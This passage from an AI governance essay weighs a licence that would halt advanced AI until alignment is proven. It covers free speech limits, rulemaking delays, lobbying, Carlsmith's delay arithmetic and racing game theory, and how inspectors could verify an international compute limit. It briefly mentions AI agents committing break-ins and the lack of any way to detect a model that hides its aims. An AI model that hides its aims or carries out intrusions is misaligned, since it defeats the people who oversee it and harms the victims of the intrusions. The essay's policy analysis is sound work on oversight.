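An impassable condition would also make the licence look more like a ban. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium could come close to the kind of censorship that courts almost never permit. The government would then have to show that it was preventing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated such damage by AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 would strengthen the government's case but still fall well short of that standard.

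Free speech law would also make it harder to slow the erosion of the threshold. Congress could try to keep better algorithms secret, as it did with nuclear weapons research under the Atomic Energy Act. But Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and academic research more strongly than it protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A court might let the government block a large model but let researchers publish a cheaper way to train one.

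The regulator would also need time to write its rules. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 for complex rules, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together, these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time needed to write the rules and answer the comments.

Mark and Scher worry that this is too slow to keep up with dangerous models, and they want Congress to create exceptions. Under a law like the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development until the rules existed, slow procedures would instead prolong the halt. Lawsuits could also prolong it. An agency must support its criteria with evidence and use them consistently, which would be difficult when experts disagree about how to measure alignment. If a court struck down the criteria but left the ban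 in place, developers would have no rules under which to apply for a licence.

### Pressure to accept less than proof

AI developers would have much more reason to fight the rule than American utilities had in the 1980s. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If a new model could bring in that much and an application cost $1 billion, even a 2% chance of approval would make applying worthwhile. The real break-even chance would be higher, because revenue isn't profit and the company's older models would earn some of that money anyway. AI companies would probably keep applying, and each refusal would give them another reason to lobby Congress.

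Some of that lobbying would appeal to national security. A government that expected AI to decide future wars would be reluctant to restrict its own military, and might let a defense agency approve models that the civilian regulator could not. President Trump did something similar for test reactors in 2025, when he let the Energy Department authorize them without the NRC. Such an exemption would keep the most advanced work going, but with less public scrutiny.

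The regulator could also end the halt by accepting weaker evidence, as Sweden did for nuclear waste. It might accept a set of tests and a monitoring plan as proof of alignment. Developers could then resume development even if nobody had found a way to detect a model that hides its aims.

There is also a respectable argument for a lower standard. Carlsmith points out that if safe AI would reduce other dangers, such as disease, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He uses an individual death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that would end or permanently cripple civilization. If safe AI removed both dangers completely, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

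He thinks several years of delay would easily pass this test, though perhaps not several decades. An impassable condition is harder to justify by this test if research stalls, because the risk from AI then stays the same while the other risks add up. At 0.1% a year, they would come to about 1% over ten years and 3% over thirty. Someone who thought the next model had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe should still prefer waiting thirty years to building it now. But if research had cut that chance to 1%, a regulator that kept demanding proof could do more harm than good.

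### What would hold a halt in place

Enforcing the rule would be fairly easy at first. AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production. Training a leading model also takes a lot of expensive equipment, so the government could start with a short list of chip suppliers, data centers and developers. A large data center is hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that inspectors might struggle to tell whether one was training an AI or updating a search engine.

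Accidents could sustain public support for the halt. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa is not sure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give opponents a memorable example. He also finds public opposition hard to predict or steer.

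Some developers want regulation, but not necessarily a licence that nobody could obtain. OpenAI presumably expects to be able to meet the national requirements it has called for, and Anthropic's draft bill would leave the burden of proof on the government.

The White House favored voluntary measures at the end of September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The agreement does not require a company to get approval before training or releasing a model. A licence nobody could obtain would therefore need a large change in American politics, perhaps after a much worse accident.

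### A halt in one country

Even a well-enforced American rule would apply only to people and companies within reach of American law. That law can reach well beyond the country's borders. AI Impacts cites the prosecution of Sam Bankman-Fried, who stood trial in the United States even though he had moved himself and his cryptocurrency company to the Bahamas. Congress could also forbid American researchers to do the restricted work abroad, but it could not easily stop a Chinese company with its own staff and chips.

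This might not matter much for a while. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States could control the most advanced development through domestic rules alone if it kept its lead. To do so, it would have to restrict exports of AI chips and protect its models from theft.

The length of the delay would depend on how far ahead American companies were. If foreign developers were a year behind and kept working at the same speed, they would reach the American level after a year and then pass it. They might take longer without new American research and chips, or less time if American experts moved abroad to join them. Meanwhile, Congress would come under growing pressure to let American companies resume development.

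An American halt on AI would probably end before better algorithms had weakened the threshold much, because a government that believed AI would decide military power could not rely on buying it from a rival. Europe, by contrast, could maintain its halt on growing modified crops partly because it could import the grain.

### Whether rivals would stop together

A halt that bound every leading developer would remove this pressure, but governments would first have to agree to it. Carlsmith argues that if racing is dangerous enough, competition over AI may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

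Suppose your country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 70, a future its rival leads at 40 and extinction at zero. These values are invented. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The last column uses the same values but lowers the risk of extinction to 5% if anyone races and 1% if nobody does.

| What the countries do | Expected value to yours, with Carlsmith's risks | With lower risks |
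|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 63 | 69.3 |
| Yours races, the rival goes slowly | 50 | 95 |
| Both race | 33 | 66.5 |
| Yours goes slowly, the rival races | 16 | 38 |

With Carlsmith's risk estimates, a country should go slowly if its rival does and race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With the lower risk estimates, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be slightly better off if they both went slowly than if they both raced.

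Whether governments would agree to stop developing AI together depends partly on how dangerous they think it is. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe AI is dangerous may race anyway. Clearer evidence of danger could change that, and would make a halt more necessary and easier to agree on.

Trust matters even if both governments are worried. With Carlsmith's risks and these values, a country should go slowly only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will too.

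The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that the terms matter as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting them.

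A freeze on AI training would raise the same objection if it left the United States permanently ahead. China might refuse to stop until it had caught up, and the United States might refuse to wait. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. The talks may help each side learn how seriously the other takes the risks, but they are far from a shared limit on training.

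### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart examine how countries could check that others were keeping to such a limit. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. New chips could instead report their own locations, by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. Engineers would first have to make those chips much harder to tamper with.

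Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. A data center could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work to check that the record was accurate. If the record accounted for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would be left for a large secret training run.

Another method is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but slow ones to the outside. These chips could still answer users' questions efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run, which has to move far more data between chips.

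A country could try to cheat by spreading a training run across many smaller sites. Groups of around 5,000 chips might be enough for this, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers as well. Scher and Thiergart also recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which could expose violations that equipment misses.

A total halt would be easier to verify than a licensing system. Inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs, but a licence would also require them to judge whether another country's model had met the alignment condition. Scher and Thiergart call the science of testing models immature. They use computing limits in their analysis partly because researchers understand AI safety too poorly to say how governments would check a safety case. An international agreement might therefore be easiest to enforce while nobody could qualify for an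 exception. Once developers claimed to have proof of alignment, each government would have to decide whether to believe its rival's regulator.

Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a halt for several decades, because too many actors might eventually be able to build dangerous AI, a new government could withdraw from the agreement, and inspectors would find it hard to detect research on better algorithms. He still thinks a shorter halt could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart describe would take years to develop, so governments would have to start work on them well before agreeing to a halt.
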